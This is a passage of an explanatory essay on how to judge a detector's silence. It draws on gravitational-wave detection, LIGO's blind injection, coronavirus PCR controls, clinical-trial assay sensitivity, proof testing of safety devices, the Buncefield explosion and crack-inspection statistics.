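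Theory can sometimes establish a high sensitivity too, but only for the detector as designed, so known positives are still useful for testing the detector that was actually built. Mathematicians know from a proof how often the Rabin–Miller test for prime numbers catches a non-prime, but a programmer who mistypes a line may end up with a program that carries out a different procedure. Trying the program on a few known non-primes might reveal the mistake. Similarly, a statistician can use the number of patients and the size of an effect to calculate a clinical trial's chance of detecting it, but the calculation assumes that the patients took their pills.

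A track record can provide known positives without a planned trial, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. The detector can also be tested after the negative result. Investigators tested a recovered beacon from Air France Flight 447 nearly two years after ships had listened for it, and its failure helped to explain why they had heard nothing. If a smoke alarm responds to smoke in the morning, it was probably working during the night, provided that nobody changed the battery in between. A later test can reveal a fault that developed after an earlier one, though testing both before and after is better still.

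People who leave the check until later may run it only when they dislike the result. A company that hoped its product would pass has little reason to question a test that found nothing wrong. It should therefore commit to the check before it sees the result.

After these objections, the argument supports only a weaker rule, that a detector's silence deserves no more weight than one's justified confidence in its sensitivity. Wright makes a similar claim in *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), where he says that measuring something with a tape gives no better grounds for belief than one independently has for thinking that the tape was accurate and was used and read properly. The rule limits only how much the silence adds to one's confidence in safety, and total confidence can be higher if the hazard is rare.

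With no false alarms, a single silence multiplies the odds of the property by 1 minus the probability-weighted average of s. One silence from a detector known to have s = 0.5 is therefore as strong evidence as one silence from a detector that is equally likely to be perfect (s = 1) or dead (s = 0). Repeated independent trials strengthen the evidence only for the first detector, because more silence cannot remove the doubt about whether the second is dead.

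### The experimenter's regress

Confidence in the detector needs its own justification, and so does whatever justifies it. To end this chain, Wright argues that people are entitled to trust some things without evidence, provided they have no good reason for doubt and any attempt to check would rely on assumptions that are no more secure. A smoke alarm meets neither condition, because many alarms turn out to be dead and anyone can test one with a can of aerosol. Testing is harder when the detector is meant to find something nobody has ever detected, because there is no agreed equivalent of smoke.

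In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Weber looked for moments when cylinders about 1,000 kilometres apart vibrated together, and found more of them than chance would explain. Other groups then built detectors and found nothing.

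The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed many of the physicists involved and argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that they were caught in an "experimenter's regress". To learn whether waves of the strength Weber claimed were reaching the Earth, they needed a good detector. To learn whether a detector was good, they had to see whether it gave the right answer, which depended on whether the waves were reaching the Earth. If they were, Weber's detector was good and the ones that found nothing were bad. Otherwise, the reverse was true.

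Collins had also studied physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. They often failed, but Collins says there was never any doubt about when a laser was working, in a passage quoted in Franklin's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. Its beam was plain to see. Physicists looking for gravitational waves had no such check. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises the conclusion that only an agreement coming essentially from outside the experiment can break the circle.

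The obvious way out is calibration, in which physicists feed the detector a substitute signal of known strength. Weber's critics sent small pulses of energy into their cylinders and confirmed that their equipment detected them. Weber's method of analysis did badly on such pulses. He replied that a real wave might produce a signal of a different shape, which his method was better at finding. Collins thought that the pulses could not settle this, because using them as a test assumes that a gravitational wave acts on a cylinder in much the same way as a pulse does. That was part of what was in dispute. In Collins's view, Weber hurt his own case by agreeing to the calibration at all. (AI researchers face the same problem when they train a fault into a model in order to try out an audit.)

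Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied that the case is unusual and that the physicists still had good reasons for their verdict. In most experiments, he says, nobody seriously doubts that the substitute signal is adequate. Franklin (2008) explains in *Experiment in Physics* that the critics relied on more than calibration. They exchanged data and computer programs to check each other's work. They also analysed their own recordings by Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. Weber had admitted to a programming error that produced spurious coincidences. He had also reported coincidences with another laboratory's detector when the two sets of data were recorded four hours apart. An article in Nautilus dates the consensus against Weber's claim to 1975.

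The four-hour mistake is particularly damaging because it does not depend on any assumption about what gravitational waves are like. Two recordings made four hours apart cannot contain the same passing wave, so Weber's procedure had detected a signal where there was none. The regress makes it hard to measure a detector's sensitivity to something new, but physicists can always measure its false-alarm rate by shifting one recording in time and counting the coincidences that remain.

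Collins is right that the pulses could not prove that the silent detectors would respond to a real wave, but they only had to make it more probable. Suppose a physicist starts out 50% sure that Weber's waves exist, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a critic's detector cannot respond to real waves at all. If a detector that can respond has a sensitivity of 0.9, the critic's silent detector lowers the probability of the waves to 35%. If successful calibration first reduces the chance of a useless detector to 10%, the same silence lowers the probability of the waves to 16%. The physicist has reason to think that a detector that responds to pulses is more likely to respond to waves, because general relativity, the main reason for expecting the waves in the first place, predicts how they would move a cylinder. If that prediction were wrong, however, all the silent detectors might have failed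 together, and adding more of the same kind would not have helped.

### A fake signal at LIGO

Later physicists tested a much larger part of their procedure. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has one site in Washington State and another in Louisiana. Each uses lasers to measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors four kilometres apart. By 2010 LIGO had been running for years without a detection. The collaboration had authorised a few of its members to add fake signals secretly by moving the mirrors. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not when, or whether it had.

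On 16 September 2010, the LIGO detectors and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, picked up what looked like two very dense objects spiralling into each other. The signal seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called it the Big Dog. They estimated that noise would imitate a signal this strong about once in 7,000 years. They spent months checking it and drafted a paper announcing the discovery. On 14 March 2011, at a meeting in Arcadia, California, they opened the envelope that held the answer and learned that the signal was fake.

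The exercise had put a known positive through the mirrors, the electronics, the software and the arguments among several hundred physicists. The arguments matter because people can fail to report a signal that their instruments have detected. Collins, who was following the collaboration at the time, describes an earlier injection in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011). The physicists noticed that signal in 2007, but after long debate decided it was too weak to announce as a discovery.

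The Big Dog also made it easier to believe the rest of the run, in which LIGO found no real waves. If two similar objects had merged at a similar distance while the detectors were running, the physicists would probably have noticed. But this was one success, and a procedure with a sensitivity of only 5% would pass such a test one time in twenty. The physicists also knew that a fake signal was possible, which may have made them either more or less careful than usual. To measure sensitivity properly, LIGO's analysts use computers to add large numbers of simulated signals to recorded data. These trials give much better statistics than a single secret injection, but they don't test the mirrors or most of the human judgement.

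The injection also did not close the gap that Collins had pointed out. Equipment on the site, not a gravitational wave, had pushed the mirrors, in a pattern that theorists had calculated. If real waves acted on the mirrors differently, or took an unexpected form, the Big Dog would not have revealed it.

Better evidence came on 17 August 2017, after an upgrade had made LIGO much more sensitive and it had begun detecting waves. LIGO and Virgo recorded the merger of two neutron stars, and about 1.7 seconds later NASA's Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. Telescopes then found the merger's fading glow in a galaxy about 130 million light-years away. This was the first gravitational-wave signal whose source physicists could confirm by other means. The waves were far too weak for Weber's cylinders to have detected.

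## Positive controls in laboratories and drug trials

LIGO's physicists only occasionally test their procedure with a secret known positive, but medical laboratories include known positives in every batch of samples, because one spoiled chemical could make every patient in the batch look healthy.

### The controls in a coronavirus test

The standard laboratory test for the coronavirus uses PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material repeatedly until there is enough to measure. Short pieces of DNA called primers match the stretch and start the copying, and a fluorescent label glows more brightly as the copies build up. The US public health agency instructs laboratories using its version of the test to look for two stretches of the virus, N1 and N2, and a human gene, RNase P (CDC, 2023). Each counts as present if the glow crosses a threshold within 40 rounds of copying.

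A technician extracts the genetic material from the patients' swabs and puts it into wells on a plate. The first column is the negative control, which contains water instead of a sample. If it glows, something has probably contaminated the run, and a patient's positive result could be contamination too. Harmless human cells grown in a laboratory go through extraction alongside the swabs. They should show RNase P but no virus, and if RNase P is missing, the extraction has probably failed. The last column holds the positive control, laboratory-made RNA that should give a signal for all three targets. If it doesn't, the primers or other chemicals have probably failed.

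RNase P also acts as a control inside each patient's sample, since a good swab picks up human cells. The table shows which conclusion each combination of results allows.

| Controls on the plate | N1 and N2 | RNase P in the patient's sample | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one wrong | Any result | Any result | Run invalid: repeat it |
| All correct | Both present | Present or absent | Virus detected |
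| All correct | Only one present | Present or absent | Inconclusive: repeat the test |
| All correct | Both absent | Present | Virus not detected |
| All correct | Both absent | Absent | Invalid: repeat, then take a new swab |

A missing RNase P signal invalidates a negative result but not a positive one. If the test detects the virus, the sample was evidently adequate, even if it held few human cells. When the test detects neither the virus nor RNase P, the swab may never have touched the patient.

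In most home rapid antigen tests, the control line shows only that liquid from the swab has carried dyed antibodies far enough along a paper strip. If the virus is present, some of these antibodies stick at the test line. The control line catches them with or without virus, so it would appear even if nobody had put the swab in a nose. To learn whether the kit can detect the virus, someone would have to try another strip from the same box on a sample known to contain it.

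Detecting RNase P shows that the swab picked up human cells and that extraction and copying worked, but it doesn't show that the N1 and N2 primers worked. The positive control shows that those primers worked, but it doesn't test extraction, because the technician adds its RNA straight to the wells. Together the two controls cover the laboratory's work, but they can't show whether the patient was tested too early. A patient tested the day after catching the virus may get a negative result even when every control works.

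The positive control also would not reveal that the virus had mutated, because the control's RNA carries the sequence that the primers were made to match. CDC checked for mutations by comparing the primers with 615,472 virus genomes. At any given position, fewer than 1% of the genomes had a mismatch, and CDC judged the risk of missed infections to be very low. This is another case of learning about a detector's sensitivity without trying it on known positives. But the genomes dated from March 2021 or earlier, before Omicron appeared, and according to the 2023 instructions, the test may perform differently on new variants.

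### Spiked samples and the detection limit

A positive control usually contains plenty of the target, so it doesn't show the smallest amount the test can detect. Laboratories measure that with *spiked samples*, which are realistic samples with a known amount of the target added. CDC had no measured stocks of the virus when it developed its test, so its staff added synthetic viral RNA to a mixture of human cells and the liquid used to transport swabs, and put this through both extraction and PCR.

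They then diluted the RNA and tested 20 samples at each concentration. With one extraction kit, the N1 primers detected the RNA in all 20 samples at about 3.2 copies per microlitre, in 19 at 1 copy and in 13 at 0.32. The N2 primers detected it in 20, 17 and 9 samples at the same concentrations. CDC defines the *detection limit* as the lowest concentration at which at least 95% of samples test positive. A positive result requires both N1 and N2 to detect the RNA, so the limit for the whole test with this kit was about 3.2 copies per microlitre.

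The test's sensitivity, s, therefore depends on how much virus the sample contains, and "not detected" means that the sample probably contains less than the detection limit. Some laboratories mix several patients' samples to use fewer tests, and CDC requires them to warn that this can hide low levels of virus. Mixing five samples in equal parts dilutes each fivefold, so a sample just above the limit would fall well below it.

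A laboratory can also spike part of a patient's sample with the substance the test detects. If the spiked part tests positive and the rest negative, the patient's sample probably contains less than the detection limit. If both test negative, something in the sample is probably blocking the reaction, so the negative result isn't evidence that the substance is absent. The RNase P control in CDC's test can also reveal some blockages. But swabs usually pick up many human cells, so the test could still detect RNase P when a mild blockage makes it miss a trace of virus.

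Chemists used to mean very different things by "detection limit". In a 1968 paper, Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US standards agency NIST, applied eight common definitions to the same measurement of radioactivity. The highest limit was nearly 1,000 times the lowest (NIST, *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*).

Currie replaced them with three levels. One, the determination limit, is the signal above which a laboratory can measure the amount with a stated precision. The other two concern detection. Suppose that readings from a *blank*, a sample with none of the target, vary around a known average in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The laboratory first chooses how often it will accept a false alarm. If f is to be 5%, it should report a detection only when a reading exceeds the blank's average by more than

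L_C = 1.645σ.

This is the *critical level*. A sample whose true signal is exactly L_C will give readings above L_C half the time and below it the other half, so its s is only 0.5. To be detected 95% of the time, a sample needs a true signal another 1.645σ higher:

L_D = L_C + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

This is Currie's detection limit. It assumes that readings vary as much with the target present as without it, and that the laboratory has measured the blank often enough to know its average well. If the laboratory measures one blank and subtracts it from one sample, the difference varies √2 times as much as a single reading, and the two detection levels rise to 2.33σ and 4.65σ.

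In Currie's example, a detector counts for ten minutes against a background of 20 counts per minute, so the background averages 200 counts, with a standard deviation of about 14. If that average is well known, the critical level is about 23 counts above it and the detection limit is about 47 above it. The detector registers a tenth of the radioactive decays, so a source needs about 470 decays in ten minutes to have a 95% chance of detection.

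A reading below the critical level, L_C, has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 (0.05/0.95) for a sample at the detection limit, L_D, 0.53 for one at L_C, and 0.78 for one with a true signal of 1σ. "Not detected" is therefore strong evidence against a large amount but almost no evidence against a small one. A laboratory should report L_D along with the result. If a poison can do harm at levels below L_D, "not detected" does not mean that the water is safe to drink.

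### When a trial finds no difference between two drugs

Clinical trials are also a kind of detector, designed to pick up differences between treatments. A company may compare a new drug with an established one and find that patients do about as well on either. This result doesn't by itself show that both drugs work, because patients would also do about as well on either if neither had worked in that trial.

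The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is the US edition of a guideline agreed with regulators in Europe and Japan. It uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". Finding that one treatment is better than another demonstrates that the trial had this ability, but finding no difference does not.

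A trial without assay sensitivity will fail if the company wants to show that its drug beats a placebo, and the company will lose its money. But if the company wants to show that its drug is about as good as an established one, the same defect can make a useless drug look effective. In that kind of trial, the company has less reason to make sure that patients have the disease or take their pills. Doctors who know that every patient is getting an active drug may also rate doubtful cases as successes, which makes the two groups look more alike. The company still has some reason to be careful, because it has to show that its drug is not worse than the established one by more than a set margin, and random errors widen the range of differences that the results allow.

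Many researchers didn't set a margin. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of the reports, the researchers made the claim after testing for a difference and finding no significant one. A quarter of the trials had 20 patients or fewer in each group.

### Antidepressants and the third arm

Drugs for depression are hard to tell apart because many patients improve on a placebo. In one trial, 40% of patients responded to the amino acid tryptophan and 55% to amitriptyline, a standard antidepressant. The researchers concluded that tryptophan worked, though other studies failed to show this. Perhaps 40% would also have responded to a placebo.

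A three-arm trial answers that question by giving a third group a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial could detect a working drug, so the new drug's failure is evidence against it. If neither beats the placebo, the trial is largely uninformative. If the new drug beats the placebo, that is evidence for it, however the established drug performs.

A trial of St John's wort, a herbal remedy, published in 2002 shows how much difference a placebo group can make. About 24% of patients with moderately severe depression responded fully to the herb and 25% to sertraline, an established antidepressant. Without a placebo group, the herb would have looked about as good as the drug. But 32% responded fully to the placebo. The researchers concluded that the trial did not support the herb, but allowed that low assay sensitivity might explain the result. The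 trial did have some ability to detect a drug effect, because sertraline beat the placebo on a secondary measure, a rating of overall improvement.

Antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo in trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found 30 placebo-controlled trials, with 13,747 patients, in the FDA's files on four newer antidepressants. Half were positive and half negative, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, MedWorks Media's summary of their paper. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports an earlier analysis of all 38 trials behind the first approvals of six popular antidepressants. Only 43% of those trials favoured the drug.

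These figures make a two-arm comparison weak evidence. Suppose that half of all depression trials could not distinguish the established drug from a placebo, and that a new drug starts with a 50% chance of working. A useless drug would then look as good as the established one at least half the time, so matching the established drug raises the probability that the new drug works to at most 67%. The same result is much more persuasive if a placebo arm shows that the established drug worked in that trial.

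One success by the established drug does not show that the trial is very sensitive, though. If a trial has only an even chance of detecting the effect of each of two equally good drugs, it will often detect one and miss the other. Researchers should therefore compare the two drugs directly before concluding that the new one is worse.

Critics of antidepressants explain the failures differently. *Relabeling* argues that an antidepressant should be consistently and clearly better than a placebo, and points out that in the 38 trials the average difference was less than 2 points on a standard depression scale. On this view, the trials failed because the effect is small, not because they are especially bad detectors. FDA says there is no doubt that the standard drugs are effective, because many well-run trials have shown an effect. These positions are compatible, because trials of ordinary size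 will often miss a small real effect (the section on power explains how to calculate how often).

A company can also abuse the idea of assay sensitivity by calling any disappointing trial insensitive. *Antidepressant Efficacy for Depression in Children and Adolescents* argues that most industry trials in young people were "failed" rather than negative, citing problems with how the companies designed and ran them, and that analysts should leave them out when they pool results. Those problems may be real, but the review also reports high placebo response and small differences between drug and placebo, which is what a useless drug would produce in patients who tend to get better anyway. An active comparator would help settle the matter, as would criteria for a failed trial that researchers had written down before seeing the results.

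The FDA approved the antidepressant gepirone although only 2 of 12 short-term trials were positive, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The FDA decided that these two met the legal requirement. Three studies suggested that gepirone was worse than an active comparator, and such a finding shows that a trial was able to detect a difference between treatments. The usual difficulty of depression trials therefore may not explain all ten of the other results.

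Gepirone's count of successful trials, 2 out of 12, also looks poor. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of significantly beating a placebo in any one trial, which gives it a 3.2% chance of succeeding in exactly 2 of 12 independent trials. A drug that succeeds half the time, as the newer antidepressants did, has only a 1.6% chance of exactly two successes. Gepirone's record is therefore twice as probable for a useless drug as for a typical antidepressant. A weaker drug that succeeds in one trial out of six has a 30% chance of producing this record, so it fits much better than either.

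### Is it right to give patients a placebo?

One objection to a placebo arm is that some sick people will go without a drug that could help them. Taeuber recognised this problem in *Comparison of nomifensine and placebo* (1977) while arguing that antidepressant trials need placebos. The FDA accepts the objection where an existing treatment prevents death or permanent harm, except in rare cases, such as when the treatment is so toxic that many patients refuse it. Otherwise, it generally considers a placebo acceptable if patients know what treatments are available, understand how delay could affect them and are free to refuse.

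Researchers can also reduce the harm by putting fewer patients in the placebo group, stopping the placebo after a short period, or moving patients to an effective drug as soon as they get worse. In many cancer trials, everyone receives the standard treatment, and some patients also receive the new drug while the others receive a placebo. A trial without a placebo also raises an ethical problem if it cannot show whether the new drug works, because patients have taken the risks of an untested drug and researchers have learned very little from it.

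Researchers who want to omit the placebo can rely on historical evidence. If similar past trials regularly found the established drug better than a placebo, the new trial could probably have detected that difference too. The new trial must resemble the old ones in its patients, doses, other treatments and measurements, and researchers must check afterward that it did. This works well for many infections, because far more patients recover with an effective antibiotic than without one.

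Testing whether a new drug is about as effective as an existing one works badly for depression. FDA lists depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions in which effective drugs do not reliably beat a placebo. Past trials therefore don't establish a minimum effect that the existing drug can be assumed to have, so the new drug has to be shown to work better than its comparator.

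Historical evidence can also go out of date. Clot-dissolving drugs save lives after a heart attack, so testing a new one against a placebo would be unethical. But hospitals began to reopen blocked arteries by other means, which may have changed how much benefit the drugs add, so earlier trials no longer give a dependable estimate of it. In such cases, the FDA says, "it may be very difficult to study new drugs at all". Researchers may still be able to test the new drug as an addition to standard treatment, but this shows only whether the combination works better than standard treatment alone.

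### Choosing a positive control for a safety trial

A placebo arm alone is not enough to test whether a drug causes harm. If equal numbers of people feel ill on the drug and on the placebo, the drug may be harmless or the trial may have been unable to detect the harm. The FDA therefore says that such a trial should ordinarily include a third treatment known to cause that harm.

Researchers use a positive control when they test whether a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. They measure the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that lasts roughly 400 milliseconds, because drugs that lengthen it can set off a dangerous rhythm. Regulators are concerned about an average increase of about 5 milliseconds. Some of the healthy volunteers in the trial take a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly, most often the antibiotic moxifloxacin.

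The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022) sets two conditions for accepting a negative result. The study must show a statistically significant increase with the positive control and be able to detect an increase of about 5 milliseconds. A control with a much larger effect can meet the first condition without showing that the study meets the second, just as an alarm that sounds for a burst of aerosol at close range may still miss a small fire.

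Researchers can choose a control whose effect is close to 5 milliseconds. Or they can use a stronger one and check whether the study still detects a small increase before the effect peaks or as it wears off. Either way, the size and timing of the control's effect should be close to what earlier studies found. If the increase is unusually small, the study may also be underestimating the new drug's effect.

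The EMA allows researchers to leave out the positive control if they have data on the new drug at concentrations well above the highest patients are likely to reach, commonly twice as high. A drug that lengthens the interval usually lengthens it more at higher concentrations, so a working study is more likely to detect the effect. But the higher dose does not show that the study is working. If someone had mixed up the recordings from the drug and placebo groups, doubling the dose would not reveal the mistake, whereas a positive control in the same study might.

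## Proof tests and probability of detection in engineering

Engineers rely on many devices that do nothing for years and then have to work immediately. A shutdown valve on a gas pipeline stays open until there is a leak, and a sprinkler pump stands idle until there is a fire. People soon notice when a pump that runs every day breaks down, but a seized standby pump or a shutdown valve stuck open goes unnoticed until there is an emergency or a test.

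IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, requires *proof tests*. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, define these as carefully planned periodic tests designed to reveal every hidden dangerous fault, but add that real tests often miss some.

### How often a standby device is dead

Suppose hidden faults arise at a steady rate of λ a year, and somebody tests the device every T years and immediately repairs any fault. If λT is small, the probability that a fault arises between one test and the next is about λT. The fault is equally likely to start at any point in that interval, so on average it lasts for half of it. An emergency at a random moment therefore finds the device dead with a probability of about

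λT/2.

Engineers call this the *average probability of failure on demand*. It corresponds to d, the probability of a dead detector in the earlier formula, but engineers can calculate it from failure records instead of guessing. If λ is 0.02 a year, the probability is 1% with yearly tests and 0.5% with tests every six months.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels by this figure. Level 1 allows a probability of failure between 1% and 10%, and each higher level is ten times stricter. IEC 61511, a related standard for oil, chemical and similar plants, requires companies to use the calculation to decide how often to test, as Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains.

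### Faults that the test cannot reveal

The formula assumes a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that this means test conditions match those in a real emergency, the test reveals every hidden fault without causing new ones, and repairs leave the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to the truth.

Let C be the *coverage* of the test, meaning the share of hidden faults that it reveals. Faults outside this share remain until somebody replaces or completely overhauls the device after L years, so the earlier reasoning applies to them with L in place of T. The probability of failure on demand becomes

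CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2.

Suppose again that λ = 0.02 and T = 1, and that the device has a life of ten years and the test reveals 60% of faults. The faults that the test can reveal contribute 0.6% and the others contribute 4%, for a total of 4.6%. A complete test would give 1%. (All these inputs are illustrative.)

Testing more often hardly helps. Monthly tests with the same coverage would reduce the figure only from 4.6% to 4.05%, whereas a yearly test that revealed 90% of faults would reduce it to 1.9%. These figures are averages, and reliability declines steadily over time. Just before replacement, about 8% of the devices that have passed every test are dead.

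Companies often install a second device as a backup, but this makes coverage even more important. Suppose either of two switches can stop the flow, their faults are independent, and somebody tests both on the same day each year. If the tests detect every fault, both switches are dead about 0.013% of the time. With 60% coverage, both are dead about 0.27% of the time, about twenty times as often, because undetected faults build up in both switches over the same ten years. A mistake in the instructions that disabled both switches would raise the risk further.

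To estimate C, engineers list the ways a device can fail, estimate how common each one is, and judge how often the test would reveal it. For example, closing a valve completely reveals whether it is stuck, but not whether it leaks when closed. Valve Magazine (2017) puts the typical coverage of this test at about 70%, or possibly much less if the valve has to shut tightly. Because full closure may require stopping the whole plant, operators sometimes move the valve only 15% or 20% of the way. They can do this partial test more often, and it still shows whether the valve is stuck.

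Some gaps in coverage are hard to avoid. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that nobody would want to test the fire detectors on an offshore platform by starting a fire. A test can also cause faults, either through wear or through a mistake in putting the device back into service. If a fraction h of tests leaves the device dead until the next test, the probability of failure on demand rises by about h, and testing more often does not reduce that increase.

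### What a smoke alarm's test button covers

Studies from the late 1970s and early 1980s estimated that about 3% of home smoke alarms fail each year. Lee (2012) explains in *Smoke Alarm Paradox* that the advice to replace alarms after ten years, by which time roughly 30% would have failed, is based on this estimate. If nobody ever tests an alarm, the chance that it is dead when a fire starts is λL/2, or 15%. A complete test every month would reduce this to about 0.1%.

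Lee also quotes an estimate that a home with yearly tests would go without a working alarm for 33.5 weeks in ten years, compared with 5 weeks for monthly tests. These figures seem too high. They should be about 10 weeks and 1.5 weeks if alarms fail at the stated rate and a dead alarm takes two weeks to replace. Monthly testing would still reduce the time without a working alarm by a similar proportion, but by fewer weeks.

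These calculations assume the monthly test is complete, but pressing the button may not test everything. Some buttons test more than the horn and battery. According to Intertek, a product-testing company, a revised Canadian standard requires the button to simulate a set level of smoke in the sensing chamber, either mechanically or electrically. This tests whether the alarm reacts to the signal that smoke would produce. But no smoke has to enter the chamber, so an alarm with paint over its openings could still pass.

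The button's coverage also depends on how alarms usually fail. Lee cites a 1994 survey that found they tend to fail completely rather than gradually lose sensitivity, and a button is good at revealing complete failures. Nelson (1979), in *The need for full-function test features in smoke detectors*, expected both kinds of fault and recommended a built-in test of the detector's full function.

A household can combine the button with a smoke test. Suppose the button reveals 80% of faults (an invented figure) and the failure rate is 3% a year. Pressing it every month and replacing the alarm after ten years gives a 3.1% chance that the alarm will not work in a fire. If the household also does a complete test with artificial smoke once a year, the chance falls to 0.4%. The Red Cross recommends using aerosol smoke only if the manufacturer permits it.

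In larger buildings, US fire codes require more than pressing the test button. System Sensor (2006), a guide by a detector manufacturer, describes the rules in the 2002 edition of NFPA 72, the national fire alarm code. An inspector looks for visible problems, such as dust covers builders have left on the detectors, and a technician does a smoke entry test every year. Some detectors also sound when someone holds a magnet against them, which is a convenient way to test the alarm circuit and any fire doors it controls, but System Sensor (2006) warns that this does not replace the smoke entry test.

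An older edition of the code, reproduced by the University of Colorado, also requires technicians to measure how much smoke sets off the detectors. They must do this within a year of installation and every other year after that, with longer gaps allowed for detectors that stay within their range. The code exempts houses with one or two dwellings. Security Sales & Integration's *5 Approved Methods for Testing Smoke Detectors* lists five permitted methods. One uses a control panel that signals when a detector has drifted out of range, so technicians don't always have to visit each detector.

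Newer home alarms may check some of what a smoke test covers and the test button doesn't. Intertek lists a 2024 addition to UL 217, the US standard for smoke alarms, that covers alarms with a built-in test of whether smoke can enter. Even an alarm that passes every test may respond faster to some fires than to others, as NIST (2008) found when it compared flaming and smouldering fires.

### The silent switch at Buncefield

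At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, workers who tested a safety switch probably disabled it in the process. The Competent Authority, made up of the two British agencies that jointly regulate such sites, published the official account of what followed in *Buncefield* (2011).

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow through a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling. Three high-level alarms depended on the same gauge, and none sounded. The supervisors were used to waiting for those alarms.

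A separate high-level switch was supposed to sound another alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it stayed silent too. By 5:37 petrol was spilling out of the tank's roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

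The switch was designed to work when the tank's floating lid rose and lifted a weight, which raised a magnet. To test it, a worker could raise the magnet with a lever and set off the alarm without filling the tank. The worker then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. If the lever dropped any lower, the switch stopped working. The lower position was useful only when the model served as a low-level switch, which nobody needed on Tank 912.

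The contractor that installed the switch in July 2004 left off the padlock, apparently because its staff thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering. The manufacturer had not told them its purpose. After the periodic tests, workers left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. A worker could therefore raise the lever, see that the alarm worked, and then disable the switch by letting go.

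Testing this switch more often would not have helped, because each test was another chance to disable it. Someone needed to check the position of the lever after each test. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on anyone remembering the padlock.

The site also had plenty of warning about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and the operations manager did not know how often it was sticking. Staff could also have noticed the fault on the display, since the level should not stay constant while petrol is pouring in. Later versions of the gauge system could sound an alarm when it did.

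The site's control screen also showed an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and the contractor's staff had never tested it. In 2004, site staff kept using Tank 912 for about three months after discovering that its previous high-level switch was broken. The Competent Authority found that auditors had checked whether safety systems were in place, but not whether people used them or whether they worked.

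### How small a crack can inspectors find?

In the proof-test formula, a device is either working or dead, but a working detector may still miss small faults. Aircraft inspectors look for cracks in metal with ultrasound, electric currents, or dyes that seep into the surface. They nearly always find a long crack and nearly always miss a microscopic one, so a single value of s would mean very little. Engineers instead plot a *probability-of-detection curve*, which gives s for each crack length, much as a laboratory measures how often a test detects a virus at each concentration.

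MIL-HDBK-1823, a US Defense Department handbook, explains how to measure the curve. Engineers prepare metal specimens with cracks of different lengths, mix in some without cracks, and give them to inspectors who don't know which are which. If the inspectors report only whether they found a crack, engineers can fit the curve

ln[s/(1 − s)] = b₀ + b₁ ln a,

where a is the length of the crack and b₁ shows how quickly detection improves as cracks get longer. The handbook recommends at least 60 cracked sites for results of this kind. It recommends at least 40 if an instrument also records the strength of each signal, which carries more information than a simple hit or miss.

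Suppose a fitted curve shows that inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a 0.5 mm crack, 50% at 1 mm, 90% at 2 mm and 97% at 3 mm. If they never give false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a 3 mm crack by 0.03, but the odds of a 0.5 mm crack by 0.9.

The specimens are only a sample, so the length at which inspectors find 90% of cracks may be greater than 2 mm. Engineers allow for this by calculating an upper limit with 95% confidence, written a₉₀/₉₅. If this limit is 2.4 mm, designers assume that a part that has just passed inspection contains a 2.4 mm crack in the worst possible place. They calculate how long that crack would take to become dangerous and schedule another inspection well before then, so their plan doesn't depend on the part having no cracks.

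NASA-STD-5009, a NASA standard for inspecting metal parts whose failure could be catastrophic, uses the same target of 90% detection with 95% confidence.

### How many known flaws must inspectors find?

Measuring the whole curve takes many specimens, so engineers sometimes test inspectors on cracks of about one size. If they find all of the cracks in a set of 29, this supports a sensitivity of at least 90% for cracks of that size, with 95% confidence.

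The number comes from asking how easily a worse procedure could pass. If inspectors have exactly a 90% chance of finding each crack, and the results are independent, their chance of finding all 29 is

0.9²⁹ = 0.047.

An inspection procedure with a sensitivity of 90% or less has less than a 5% chance of detecting all 29 cracks in a test. With 28 cracks, the chance could be slightly above 5%, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052.

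Engineers can allow a miss if they use more cracks. With 46 cracks and a sensitivity of 90%, the chance of missing none is 0.9⁴⁶ and the chance of missing exactly one is 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵. These add up to 0.048, so finding 45 out of 46 also supports a sensitivity of at least 90%. The table gives the smallest number of known flaws needed for 95% confidence.

| Sensitivity to be shown | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
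|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
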